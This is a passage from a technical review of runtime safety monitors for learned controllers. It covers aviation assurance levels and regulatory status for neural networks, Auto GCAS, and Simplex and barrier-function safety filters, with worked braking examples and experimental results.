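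An A320 crew encountered similar symptoms in March 1996, long before L104 existed. In the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*, the captain described a pitch fault message from ELAC 2, then jumps of about 100 feet up and down, and later a pitch fault message from ELAC 1. The crew declared an emergency and landed without injuries. Similar symptoms alone don't show that the two flights had the same cause.

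### Auto GCAS: a monitor for the pilot

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began fielding on F-16 fighters in 2014, has a more visible record of success. It is meant to intervene when a pilot is flying towards the ground because they are unconscious, disoriented or distracted.

The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it immediately rolled upright and pulled up hard. It compares this path, plus a safety margin, with a stored map of the terrain. The pilot keeps control while the predicted recovery clears the ground. When the margin is about to run out, the system flies the recovery and then returns control to the pilot.

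Fighter pilots dive steeply and fly low on purpose, and they would soon switch off a collision-avoidance system that kept interrupting them. The designers therefore ranked avoiding collisions last of three requirements, after doing no harm and not impeding the pilot. The system waits until a pilot who meant to pull up would almost certainly have done so. This late trigger keeps nuisance activations rare but leaves little room for error in the map or in the aircraft's estimate of its own position.

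A recording made public in 2016 shows a student pilot over Arizona losing consciousness in a hard turn. The aircraft rolled into a steep dive, and Auto GCAS pulled it out. By the early 2020s, published accounts credited the system with saving about a dozen F-16s.

This monitoring problem is easier than checking a flight computer for several reasons. The forces that make a pilot black out don't disable the electronics, so the pilot and the monitor don't share that important cause of failure. The terrain hardly changes, the danger is easy to define, and one recovery manoeuvre suits almost every case. The system can't help where these conditions don't hold. For example, it won't prevent a collision with another aircraft, and it can't save an F-16 that no longer has the power or control to climb away.

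### Silent successes, exposure and selection

Accident reports alone can't establish a monitor's coverage, because engineers also need to know how many dangerous failures it caught. Misses that injure people lead to investigations, but a catch may leave only a maintenance message. Suppose investigators know of three misses. The monitors' coverage would be 91% if they also caught 30 failures, and 99.99% if they caught 30,000.

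Daniels helped build landing gear software that counted the data corruptions it found and stored the total in permanent memory. He suspects that such upsets are quite common at cruising altitude, but he gives no figure and writes that it would be interesting to know how often they really occur.

Failures can also go unnoticed. Ashmore and colleagues describe a rigorously developed front-line military aircraft, with dozens already in service, whose computers all failed and restarted as it passed through the speed of sound. It had enough momentum and mechanical control to keep flying until they restarted, and the pilot did not notice. Engineers discovered the problem only because a weapons test required them to record far more data than usual.

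A long record without accidents is also weaker evidence than it may seem. If no catastrophic flight-control failure occurred in the 40 million Airbus hours, that would show with 95% confidence only that such failures occur fewer than about 75 times per billion hours. Showing a rate below one per billion hours would take about three billion hours without a failure. Those hours would also have to come from essentially the same design in similar conditions. Experience with L103+ could not show how L104 would behave, and Ariane 4's flights led to unwarranted confidence in Ariane 5.

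The way cases are selected also affects what they show. Airbus designers chose two flights on which dissimilar computers helped, to illustrate the value of dissimilarity, while accident investigators choose cases in which harm occurred. A list of Auto GCAS saves leaves out crashes of aircraft that carried the system, and counting each save requires judging that the pilot would not have recovered in time. The list can't give a success rate without the number of dangerous dives and the number of crashes.

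An experiment can count failures even when no one gets hurt. Ashmore and colleagues describe one from 1985, in which professional programmers built a naval command and control system of about 8,000 lines. It used recovery blocks, in which an acceptance test checks a program's result. If the result fails the test, the system goes back and runs an alternative program. The mechanism dealt adequately with 165 of 222 potential failures, or about 74%. The experimenters thought that the prototype code for saving and restoring the system's state had lowered this figure. The figure accounts for the failures that the mechanism missed, but it comes from one program built to ordinary commercial standards, so it can't be used as the coverage of an aircraft monitor.

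## When may a monitor make up for a learned component that cannot be assured?

In aviation, if developers build a simple monitor to level A, they usually need to develop the complex function it checks only to level C. A neural network seems like a natural candidate for the complex function, since it can do useful things that nobody can fully verify.

Even at level C, developers of conventional software must write requirements, trace them into the code and run tests that execute every statement. The trade reduces the evidence developers need for the complex function, but it doesn't let them use a function for which they have none.

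Fenn and colleagues examine how the trade changes when the complex function is a neural network. They reason from basic principles and report no experiments, so they identify what a developer would have to show but give no evidence of how often that is possible.

### What a neural network changes

Engineers need to know the complex function's failure rate before they can determine how good its monitor must be. A monitor with 99.99% coverage is good enough for a function that errs dangerously once in 100,000 hours, but if the function errs once in 1,000 hours, the same monitor lets through 100 errors in a billion hours. Fenn and colleagues report that there is no broadly accepted way to find this rate for a neural network. They mention one claim to have found it, in a 2020 report by EASA and the company Daedalean, but much of the explanation was withheld from the published version.

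Testing can still produce a figure, but for a camera on an aircraft, that figure would apply only if the test images matched the mix of weather, light, runways and lens dirt in service.

Networks are also poor at reporting their own failures. A conventional computer can detect a corrupted memory cell or a calculation that overflows, but a network that misidentifies a road as a runway performs the same arithmetic as usual and produces output in the usual format. Fenn and colleagues found little evidence that the ordinary code that prepares a network's inputs and tidies its outputs can diagnose the network's errors either. That rules out a plain backup parallel design, in which the primary function must report its own failure, and makes a separate monitor more important.

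Some designers have tried to check a network using its own estimate of its uncertainty. In one scheme from the car industry, a network estimates the friction between tyres and road, and the system substitutes a worst-case value whenever the reported uncertainty is too high. Fenn and colleagues object that a network can report low uncertainty when its estimate is wrong, especially on inputs unlike its training data. A variant of the scheme accepts more uncertainty when the situation seems less risky. But judging the situation may require perception that nobody has assured, and accepting more uncertainty reduces the safety margin, which conflicts with an aviation principle that margins should allow for the unforeseeable.

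Level C itself is hard to demonstrate for a neural network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that engineers can't trace a requirement to particular numerical weights. Conventional test coverage measures how much of the code the tests have run, which is informative in ordinary software because an untested branch may hide an error. It loses its meaning in a neural network, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree and a single test case can achieve 100% coverage.

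Regulators and industry are therefore developing a substitute called learning assurance. Developers must show that they have found and corrected errors in the data and the training, and that the network performs well enough on inputs it has not seen before. Until regulators and industry agree on what evidence is enough, a developer can't just assign a network to level C and rely on the monitor for the rest.

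### Three conditions and a single credit

Suppose that the monitor, the switch and the fallback must all meet level A. According to Fenn and colleagues, current aviation processes then impose three conditions on the design:

- The developers assure the learned function to at least level C.
- The monitor correctly detects every failure condition of the learned function, in all operating conditions.
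- No failure condition of the learned function can make the monitor fail.

They think familiar means, such as separate processors and isolated memory, may achieve the last of these. They are unsure whether anyone can meet the other two for a neural network.

Complete detection is especially hard if the monitor has to recognise the inputs that will mislead the network. Many out-of-distribution detectors are themselves learned, so they need assurance too. A monitor that checks whether the system is within its operational design domain needs a complete description of that domain, which is hard to write for a camera that may see almost anything. Some inputs also resemble the training data but still produce a wrong answer. Fenn and colleagues call these "surprises", because the developers did not know about them beforehand and so could not specify a monitor to detect them.

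The condition is easier to meet if the monitor can detect the danger instead of its cause. In aviation, a failure condition is an effect on the aircraft or the people in it, and many different errors can lead to the same one. A monitor that reliably prevents an aircraft from flying into the ground doesn't need to identify which pixels caused the network's error. This favours functions whose dangerous results are easy to define and measure. A network used only for perception is much harder to monitor this way, because a wrong output may be plausible and harmless in most situations.

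Developers may also use the architecture to justify a lower assurance level only once. Suppose an aircraft has two independent landing-guidance systems, and the developers have already used that independence to justify level C for one of them. If that system contains a neural network, adding a monitor inside the system can't lower the network from level C to level E. The rule prevents a series of individually reasonable reductions from leaving a critical function with almost no assurance.

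Another difficulty is that the monitor's specification may depend on less rigorous tests of the network. Suppose tests show that a network performs badly in fog, so the designers have the monitor switch to the fallback when visibility drops below 2 kilometres. That limit is now a safety requirement for a level A monitor, but it came from tests done to level C. If the tests missed a weakness at 3 kilometres, even a correctly built monitor will switch too late. Fenn and colleagues point out that the developers may have to establish the limit with more rigour than the network's own development requires. This extra work reduces the saving the pattern offers.

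Switching between a neural network and a trusted alternative doesn't always reduce the level of assurance the network needs. Fenn and colleagues discuss a collision-avoidance system for drones in which neural networks replace most of a large lookup table. The system uses a table instead where the networks are known to perform poorly. Each input goes to only one channel, so nothing else catches an error in that channel. At a higher level of abstraction this is a single-channel design, and every part, including the networks, must meet the full assurance requirement. The networks save memory and power, which may still be reason enough to use them.

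### Where the monitor looks

A monitor can examine the network's inputs, its outputs or its operating environment. The table shows how each option would work for a network that uses a camera to estimate an aircraft's position relative to a runway.

| What the monitor examines | What it must know | What it could catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The camera images | Which images the network will handle wrongly | A black or frozen image | A normal-looking image that misleads the network |
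| The estimated position | Which estimates are safe to use | A sudden jump of 200 metres | A steady error of 20 metres |
| Visibility, measured by a separate sensor | Which conditions make the network unreliable | Fog | An error in clear weather |

Monitoring the inputs can give the earliest warning, because the monitor can act before a wrong output appears. But the monitor has to model the relation between the network's inputs and outputs well enough to predict errors, and if engineers could describe that relation fully, they might not need a network.

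Monitoring the outputs avoids this requirement, but it requires a definition of a safe output, which the monitor must apply without access to the network's inputs. For example, an estimate that puts the aircraft 20 metres left of the runway centreline may be an error or an accurate report of a bad approach. The monitor may also compare a new output with an expectation based on older data, because networks often run on fast, specialised hardware. Runtime assurance designs generally monitor both inputs and outputs, which provides more context but also means more signals to synchronise.

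Separate sensors make the monitor partly independent, since fog that obscures the camera's view may not affect the instrument that measures visibility. A monitor in this position checks whether the network is operating within its design domain, but only for conditions that the developers already know to be harmful. It can't check whether a particular answer is right.

Fenn and colleagues report an objection from Jha, Rushby and Shankar, who expect the primary function to have better sensors and more computing power than its monitor. These three would rather have the monitor build a model of the environment from the primary function's inputs. This gives the monitor better information about the environment but removes the protection of separate sensors, so glare on a shared camera could mislead both the monitor and the primary function.

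For a function that issues commands, monitoring the outputs seems the most promising basis for a strong safety claim, because a limit on commands can hold regardless of how the network produced them. The other two placements are useful additions, but they depend on someone anticipating what will confuse the network.

### What belongs inside the boundary

Before a camera image reaches a network, it usually passes through ordinary software that may crop it, rescale its brightness and reject missing values. More software then converts the network's output into a form the aircraft can use. Designers must decide how much of this software belongs to the monitored component, and their choice determines which code must meet level A.

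The monitor can miss errors in the image preparation if it is put inside the same boundary and given the prepared image, which developers might do because some of these steps resemble checks it performs anyway. For example, if a bug in the preparation shifts every image slightly to the left, the network and the monitor would both work from the shifted image, and the monitor might confirm a wrong position. The monitor's level A claim would depend on level C code. Raising everything inside the boundary to level A would solve that problem, but the developers would then have to assure the network to level A, which they wanted to avoid.

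If designers draw the boundary tightly around the network, the surrounding software falls outside it, and some or all of that software needs the same assurance as the monitor. There may be a lot of this software, but it is conventional, and engineers know how to verify it.

Fenn and colleagues also describe a compromise in which a separate input-assurance function checks the raw signals to the monitor's standard. Routine steps that only the network needs, such as rescaling brightness, stay with the network at the lower assurance level. In the shifted-image example, the monitor would receive a checked image from before the shift and might detect the error.

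Aviation's draft standard for machine learning makes this compromise more attractive. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the committee writing the standard, defines a "machine learning constituent" as one or more models together with the data processing needed to run them. The draft covers constituents only up to level C. A level A monitor that relied on processing inside the constituent would depend on something the draft doesn't cover at level A, so developers would do better to keep the monitor and its input checks outside the constituent.

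### What aviation authorities accept in late 2026

Neither EASA nor the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) treats a monitor as a general substitute for assuring a network. EASA comes closest to describing when a monitor can help, in its March 2024 concept paper, which is early, non-binding guidance. The paper provides for "safety risk mitigation" when developers can meet only part of its objectives for learning assurance and explainability. EASA's example is to monitor the learned component's output, disable the system when necessary and recover with a traditional backup. Another option is to let the user switch the function off.

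EASA allows a monitor to make up only for gaps in learning assurance and explainability. A monitor can't compensate for weak information security or an incomplete safety assessment, so developers still have to show what happens to the aircraft when the network is wrong. EASA also expects them to consider whether the monitor is sufficiently independent of the learned component.

According to the same paper, EASA will initially accept only applications whose learned constituents contain no items at level A or B. It adds that "no assurance level reduction should be performed for items within AI/ML constituents". On a literal reading, this still permits a level A monitor outside the constituent and a network that fully meets level C inside it. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the rule more strictly, writing that developers must give the network the full rigour of its assigned level and may not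 assume a lower criticality because it is part of a larger system. It is unclear from the wording whether an external monitor may influence which level the network is assigned.

EASA has since begun to turn its guidance into rules. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. Comments closed in March 2026, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will adapt the general framework to individual areas of aviation. Pilots have raised concerns about control in the debate over the first proposal, and Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the pilots' body ECA as saying that the label "AI" doesn't make a lower level of control or understanding possible or necessary.

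In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to advanced automation that may operate with no user present. Without a user to switch off a faulty function, the automatic monitor and its fallback would have to do more.

EASA accepts a closely related argument for software tools. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) states that AI tools may not need qualification if their outputs are "fully and independently verified". If people rely on an output in safety-related work without such verification, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk. An engineer can take as long as necessary to check a tool's whole output before anyone uses it, whereas a monitor in flight may have only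 a fraction of a second and often has no way to establish the right answer.

The FAA has started with individual projects. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a small neural network from Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins deliberately chose a low-criticality function (level D). It gave the FAA details of the network's design, operational design domain, training data, training process and test results. They then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy existing rules and recorded the agreement in an approved "issue paper", which the FAA uses for novel designs.

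Being only one software component of a larger system did not reduce the requirements the network had to meet. The case shows that a learned component can pass through existing procedures, but it hardly tests the trade between levels A and C, because the pilot remains in charge of the altitude and bad advice would have limited consequences.

Bezzecchi and colleagues also report that the FAA worries about the draft standard's emphasis on the development process over evaluation of the finished network. The agency wants requirements and evidence for properties such as the network's expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and how completely the data cover the valid inputs. Such evidence could supply some of the numbers that a monitor's designers lack. But expected error is an average, and does not show how often the network fails dangerously. A position estimate that is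 accurate to a metre on average may still be 50 metres out on an approach where an error that large is dangerous.

The draft standard, ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, is meant to give both regulators a common basis. The first edition will cover only supervised learning completed before the system enters service, so the network can't keep learning in flight. SAE International and EUROCAE state that developers can't use the standard if the safety assessment requires a level above C. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, there is no agreement yet on guidance for levels A and B.

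Publication has also slipped. The first SAE ballot closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, still lists the document as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. For now, developers who want to use the A and C trade with a neural network have no published industry standard for the level C half.

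### NASA's advice on runtime assurance

Brat and Pai (2023) wrote preliminary recommendations for NASA in *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*. They recommend assuring the monitor in proportion to the worst outcome it is supposed to prevent, and never to a lower level than the function it observes. They also say that using runtime assurance does not remove the obligation to assure that function. NASA does not certify civil aircraft, and they intended the recommendations to inform the FAA and standards bodies.

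Brat and Pai favour assuring the function as well as monitoring it, as defence in depth. Safety depends on the whole system, and a function and its monitor may interact to create hazards that neither would cause alone. Assuring the function gives some protection against interactions that the monitor's designers did not foresee. This position differs from that of ASTM F3269-21, an industry standard that supports using runtime assurance around functions without conventional development assurance.

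The recommendations also specify that the fallback must be correct and safe from any viable state in which the monitor might invoke it, and that conditions that make the primary function fail must not disable it. For example, a fallback that works only in clear weather is of little use if the network fails in fog. Developers should check that the operating conditions they assumed for the monitor and the fallback match the real ones.

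Pai also co-wrote the analysis by Fenn and colleagues, so the two documents are not independent support for the same view. Both leave open the main difficulty of what to do if developers can't assure a network to level C. Under the NASA recommendations, a better monitor can't replace that work.

### Road vehicles and industry

Standards outside aviation don't use its assurance levels, so they approach the question differently. ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles in December 2024. It builds on the car industry's existing standards for faults in electronic systems and for hazards that arise when a system works as designed but isn't capable enough. A PAS (publicly available specification) is an interim document that ISO may later develop into a full standard.

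The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, from January 2024, gives guidance on AI and functional safety across industries but sets no requirements. It classifies an AI component partly by its role in the safety function and partly by whether existing safety standards can cover the technology. One measure it describes is a supervision function that keeps the system's behaviour within safe limits. The report's successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, is intended to add requirements.

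This approach depends on whether the network performs the safety function or only works alongside it. For example, a network might choose the speed of an industrial robot while a conventional safety system stops the robot whenever a person comes too close. If the stop works at every speed the network can command, the safety case can rest mainly on the conventional system. If the network also detects the person, the conventional system can't act on a danger the network has missed, so the developers have to assure the network itself.

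## How can a monitor with a trusted fallback keep a learned controller safe?

A conventional safety system can stop an industrial robot without knowing how a neural network chose the robot's speed. The Simplex architecture extends this idea to controllers in general. Its monitor checks only whether a trusted fallback could still keep the system safe if it took over.

*ASTM F3269* (Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues) traces the name to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues, and Sha applied the idea to aerospace in 2001. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025), the idea was originally meant to let engineers try new controllers on safety-critical systems and upgrade them while the systems were running. A neural network can take the place of the new controller because the safety argument doesn't depend on how the controller works.

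### Which states the fallback can recover from

A car one metre from a wall and heading towards it at 20 m/s has not hit anything yet, but no brake can stop it in time. The recoverable set contains only the states from which the fallback, once in control, would keep the system safe from then on. Let φ(*t*; *x*) be the state the system reaches after the fallback has controlled it for *t* seconds, starting from *x*. Then *x* is recoverable if φ(*t*; *x*) is safe for every *t* ≥ 0.

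A monitor that waits until the system is about to become unsafe may act too late, because not every safe state is recoverable. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, calls assuming otherwise a common error.

Suppose a network controls the speed of a car heading for the wall at 20 m/s, and the fallback brakes at 5 m/s² until the car stops. Braking takes 20² / (2 × 5), or 40 m. But the monitor can't wait until 40 m remain, because it makes a decision only every half second and the network might accelerate at up to 2 m/s² in the meantime. In the worst case:

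- During the half second, the car travels 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5², or 10.25 m, and reaches 21 m/s.
- Braking from 21 m/s then takes 21² / (2 × 5), or 44.1 m.

The car needs 54.35 m in total, so the monitor must switch to the brakes before less than that remains. For a speed *v*, a decision period *τ*, a possible acceleration *a* and a braking rate *b*, the rule is:

distance needed = *vτ* + *aτ*² / 2 + (*v* + *aτ*)² / (2*b*)

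If the car has at least this much room, the network keeps control for another half second, because the brakes will still be able to stop the car at the next decision whatever the network does. If the car has less room, the brakes take over at once, and the previous check established that they can stop it in time. The brakes can therefore stop the car in time at every decision, provided that it had enough room at the start, even if the network is badly trained or malicious.

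A monitor that receives each command before the car carries it out can be less cautious. If the network commands a steady 20 m/s, the car needs only 50 m, with 10 m for the half second and 40 m for braking.

An aeroplane can't stop in mid-air, so its fallback must end in some other safe state. Hobbs and colleagues give as examples a circle that an aeroplane can fly indefinitely and a safe orbit for a spacecraft.

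### What the guarantee depends on

With the switching rule, safety depends not on the network but on the motion model, the sensors, the timing and the fallback. The next table shows what happens to the car if one of these four is wrong. In each case, the monitor leaves the network in control with exactly 54.35 m remaining, and the network accelerates as hard as it can.

| Assumption | What is different in reality | Speed at which the car hits the wall |
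|---|---|---|
| Motion model | A wet road limits braking to 4 m/s² | 9.4 m/s |
| Timing | The next decision comes after 0.7 seconds, not 0.5 | 7.7 m/s |
| Fallback | The brakes take 0.2 seconds to act | 6.5 m/s |
| Sensing | The wall is 2 m closer than the sensor indicates | 4.5 m/s |

Designers can allow for such errors by having the monitor switch to the fallback earlier. If they assume braking of only 4 m/s², the required distance rises to 65.4 m, and on a dry road the monitor will intervene 11 m earlier than it needs to. Such a margin does not help if the sensors fail to detect the wall.

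### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

Simplex switches between two controllers. A safety filter changes the network's command as little as possible, and only when the command would endanger the system. Many filters use a control barrier function, which assigns a number *B*(*x*) to every state *x*. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, give three conditions for it:

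- *B* is zero or positive in every state where the system may start.
- *B* is negative in every unsafe state.
- Wherever *B* is zero or positive, the command *u* satisfies ∇*B*(*x*) · (*f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*) + α(*B*(*x*)) ≥ 0.

In the last condition, *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u* is the rate at which the state changes under command *u*, so the first term is the rate at which *B* changes. The function α increases with *B* and is zero when *B* is zero. *B* can therefore fall quickly while it is large but must stop falling at zero, so a system that starts with a positive *B* never reaches an unsafe state.

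For the car, *B* can be the distance to the wall minus the braking distance, *d* − *v*² / (2*b*). If α(*B*) is 0.5 × *B*, the condition limits the acceleration to *b* × (0.5*B* / *v* − 1). At 20 m/s this gives:

| Distance to the wall | *B* | Highest acceleration the filter allows |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 m | 2.5 m/s², more than the car can produce |
| 80 m | 40 m | 0 |
| 60 m | 20 m | −2.5 m/s² |
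| 40 m | 0 | −5 m/s² |

The filter starts to restrict the car sooner than the switching monitor, but more gently. The switching monitor lets the network drive until about 54 m, then switches to the fallback, which brakes as hard as it can. The calculation for the filter assumes the filter corrects the command continuously, so one that acts only every half second needs an extra margin, as the switching rule did.

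Filters are harder to build for more complicated machines. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes constructing a barrier function for a nonlinear system with limited actuators as an open problem. The filter also has to solve an optimisation problem in every control period. For some systems, it may not finish in time, or no command may satisfy all the constraints.

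Gradually blending the two controllers' commands would avoid an abrupt change, but Jäger and colleagues warn that conflicting commands can cancel out. If the network steers left around an obstacle and the fallback steers right, an equal blend leads straight into it.

### Checking recoverability during operation

Engineers can calculate the car's recoverable set with one line of algebra. Hobbs and colleagues write that for a machine with many interacting variables, finding the set in advance may be intractable, and the available methods may find only a small part of it. The monitor can instead simulate the fallback during operation and check that the predicted path stays safe and ends in a small set of states that engineers already know to be safe, such as a car at rest. Simulating during operation also makes it easier to handle changing surroundings, but predictions become less accurate the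 further ahead they go.

Black-box Simplex, a design by Mehmood and colleagues, does not require engineers to verify the fallback beforehand. In every cycle, the fallback proposes a complete sequence of commands to bring the system to safety after the network's next command. The monitor checks this sequence. If it passes, the system stores it and carries out the network's command. If it fails, or if the check takes too long, the system follows the last sequence that passed.

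The fallback's planner could then be a neural network too, because a bad plan would fail the check and reduce performance rather than safety. The guarantee still depends on the motion model and the program that checks the plans. Jäger and colleagues caution that proving safety on demand this way risks missing deadlines on small onboard computers.

Developers can also train a neural network to act as the barrier function. This learned certificate is useful only if it satisfies the barrier function's conditions, and checking them for every possible state is slow. Henzinger and colleagues used an existing verification tool on certificates for a simulated satellite approaching another. The tool took 50 seconds for a certificate with two layers of eight neurons, but did not finish within two hours for one with eight layers of 16.

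Their monitor checks the certificate during operation, and only for states that the satellite could reach soon. It needs the limits on thrust, but not access to the controller. One test used a 16-layer certificate that the verification tool had already found to be faulty. The monitor detected violations in 5 of 323 runs when it looked four seconds ahead, and in 181 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. A faulty certificate can therefore be good enough for part of a journey, and a monitor with a short horizon may not reveal the fault until little time remains.

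The checks took less than 16 milliseconds on average, and the satellite's controller acts every 100 milliseconds. However, the proof that the monitor warns in time requires every check to finish before the next observation, so the longest check time matters more than the average. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that checks take longer near the boundary of the certified region, and that a fallback may not react in time if the system is already about to leave that region.

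### A standard set of parts

ASTM F3269-21, or ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2021), gives drone developers a common architecture for runtime assurance. It names the following parts:

- The complex function is the unassured function, such as a neural network.
- The input manager checks incoming data for consistency and supplies assured data to the other parts.
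- The safety monitor evaluates the behaviour of the complex function, the larger system or both, and selects which output to use.
- The RTA switch passes the selected output to the larger system. (RTA stands for run-time assurance.)
- The recovery function is an assured fallback, and a design may have several. A person can also fill this role.

ASTM distinguishes the predefined bounds, which the system must never cross, from the trigger threshold at which the monitor acts. In the braking example, the wall is the bound and 54.35 m is the threshold. Crossing a bound counts as a failure of the whole arrangement, even if the complex function caused it.

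The standard uses "coverage" to mean a range of operating conditions, not a share of failures. For every condition in which the complex function will operate, the developers need a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the system safe. If either is missing for a condition, they must add it or prohibit operation in that condition. For example, if a fallback can land a drone only in winds below 10 m/s, the network must not fly it in stronger winds, however well it copes with them.

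Nagarajan and colleagues, who worked on the standard, explain that the assured parts need the assurance level the complex function would otherwise have required. If a mistake by the network could be catastrophic, the input manager, monitor, switch and recovery function must all meet level A. They also write that the standard aims to let developers upgrade the complex function after approval with few changes to the certification. That aim goes further than EASA and the FAA have so far.

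When the paper was written, the working group was still discussing whether the complex function's output should pass through the input manager before the monitor reads it. Without some protection like this, malformed output from a network could corrupt the monitor.

### A machine-checked proof

Engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center have proved the Simplex argument in a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof. In Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, the untrusted controller is a black box, and the monitor checks its switching condition at least once every *τ* seconds. To prove that a particular system is always safe, developers have to prove three simpler statements:

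- The system starts in a safe state and satisfies either the monitor's condition or a separate handover condition.
- While the untrusted controller is in charge, the system stays safe, and if the monitor's condition fails, the handover condition holds.
- From any state that satisfies the handover condition, the fallback keeps the system safe for as long as it runs.

One of their examples is a drone that meets another flying straight towards it, perhaps between tall buildings. The fallback moves the drone sideways until the other has passed. If the drones must stay at least *D* apart, neither flies faster than *V*, and the fallback accelerates sideways at *A*, the untrusted controller may stay in charge while:

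gap > *D* + 2*V* × (*τ* + √(2*D* / *A*))

The square root is the time the drone needs to move sideways by *D*, and 2*V* is the highest speed at which the gap can close. With a separation of 50 m, a top speed of 15 m/s, a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s² and a check every second, the monitor must switch to the fallback before the gap shrinks to 230 m. Checking twice as often would reduce this to 215 m. Designers can use calculations like this to work out how often the sensors must deliver new readings.

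A theorem prover checks the formulas its users enter, which may differ from the published ones. In another NASA example, a drone has to keep its distance from a leader. The printed formula gives a shorter switching distance when the monitor checks less often, which can't be right. Suppose the follower can fly 10 m/s faster than the leader and brakes at 5 m/s², and the monitor checks every half second. The formula requires 9.4 m beyond the minimum spacing, but the gap could shrink by 15 m before the follower matched the leader's speed. Engineers who reuse such a rule should derive it again.

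### Steering along a runway centreline

The guarantee is mathematical, so experiments mainly test its assumptions. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) presents a Collins Aerospace demonstration in which a neural network used camera images to estimate an aircraft's distance from the centreline of a runway or taxiway. The steering relied on this estimate, and the safety requirement was to keep the aircraft on the pavement.

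Three conventional monitors estimated the same distance. One used GPS, another used ordinary image processing to find the painted line, and the third added up accelerations from the inertial sensors. The system normally used the GPS estimate. It switched to the image-processing estimate if GPS was unavailable or less accurate, and to the inertial estimate if neither of the others was available.

The monitor could leave the aircraft's speed unchanged, slow the aircraft down or stop it, depending on its current position and where it would come to rest if it braked. Slowing down was useful because halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter and gives the network time to correct its estimate. Unnecessary stops are undesirable on a runway that other aircraft need.

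To provoke errors, the team trained one network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, then trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. The monitor intervened to maintain safety in both demonstrations. These show that the design can work, but Cofer's presentation doesn't give the number of runs, missed errors or false alarms needed to judge how reliable it is.

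It is also unclear what the network contributes, since the conventional monitors can estimate the same distance. The network might be more accurate or give a more comfortable ride, but it isn't essential on a runway with good GPS reception and a clear line. Cofer mentions a related problem with the approach in general, which is that engineers may not be able to define a monitor and a fallback that are easier to verify than the network.

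### A pendulum and a rover

Nesti and colleagues tested Simplex on two machines. The first was a pendulum that a motor balances upright by turning a horizontal arm. The high-performance controller was a small neural network with 769 parameters, and the fallback was a standard linear controller.

They approximated the fallback's recoverable set by an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere in the four dimensions of the pendulum's state (two angles and two angular velocities). This gave the monitor a single instability index, which is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the ellipsoid, and the monitor switched to the fallback when the index reached 1. In the reported test, someone pushed the pendulum, the network started to lose control of it, and the fallback brought it back to balance.

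The monitor should predict where the next command will take the pendulum, because a bad command could carry it out of the recoverable set before the next check. The team left out this step of the safety argument because computing time was short and the ellipsoid was a cautious estimate. The slowest complete cycle, including the network, took 3.98 of the available 4 milliseconds. The team never saw the omission cause a problem, but without the prediction, the design's safety is supported by experiments and not guaranteed.

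The second machine was a wheeled rover with a top speed of about 3 m/s, which drove along a corridor about 20 m long. As the rover approached an obstacle, its monitor used distances from a lidar to cap its speed at 1.5 m/s, then 1 m/s, and finally to stop it. When the experimenters threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond cycle.

The side zones were kept small because larger ones would have caused many false stops in a corridor only two metres wide. Nesti and colleagues considered this acceptable because the network could not command more than 1 m/s. They then simulated an attack that doubled the network's commands to as much as 2 m/s. The monitor limited the speed several times and the rover reached the end without a safety stop. However, the justification for the small side zones no longer applied during that run, because it relied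 on a limit inside the untrusted network and so wasn't independent of it.

### Safe regions that depend on the situation

A single recoverable set has to allow for the worst conditions the system might meet, which makes it small. Jäger and colleagues instead divide the conditions into ranges and calculate a set for each in advance. Their robot must stay within a metre of the path it follows, and how well its fallback can recover depends on how sharply the path bends. During operation, the monitor finds the range of bends coming up and allows only states that are recoverable for all of them. On a gentle stretch, this gives the network more freedom than a set that also allows for hairpins.

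Before the robot carries out each command, the monitor predicts where that command would take it. In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same motion model as the calculations, looking one control period (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough. The robot never strayed more than 0.98 m from the path, even though the experimenters reversed the controller's steering for three seconds in every run.

The real robot behaved differently. The team again injected faults while it drove in circles, and the results depended heavily on how far ahead the monitor looked:

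| Prediction horizon | Times the fallback took over | Times the robot exceeded 1 m | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 0.5 s | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

The motion model left out wheel slip, motor delays and acceleration limits. A longer horizon compensated for these effects, but the team chose it by experiment, so the proof doesn't cover it. Seventy interventions without a violation are also only enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 4% would fail under the same conditions.

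In a final test, a neural network trained on human driving steered the robot along an urban track. The network needed three brief interventions in three runs, and the robot stayed within 0.42 m of the path. The monitor's calculations took at most 4.1 ms of each 50 ms control period.

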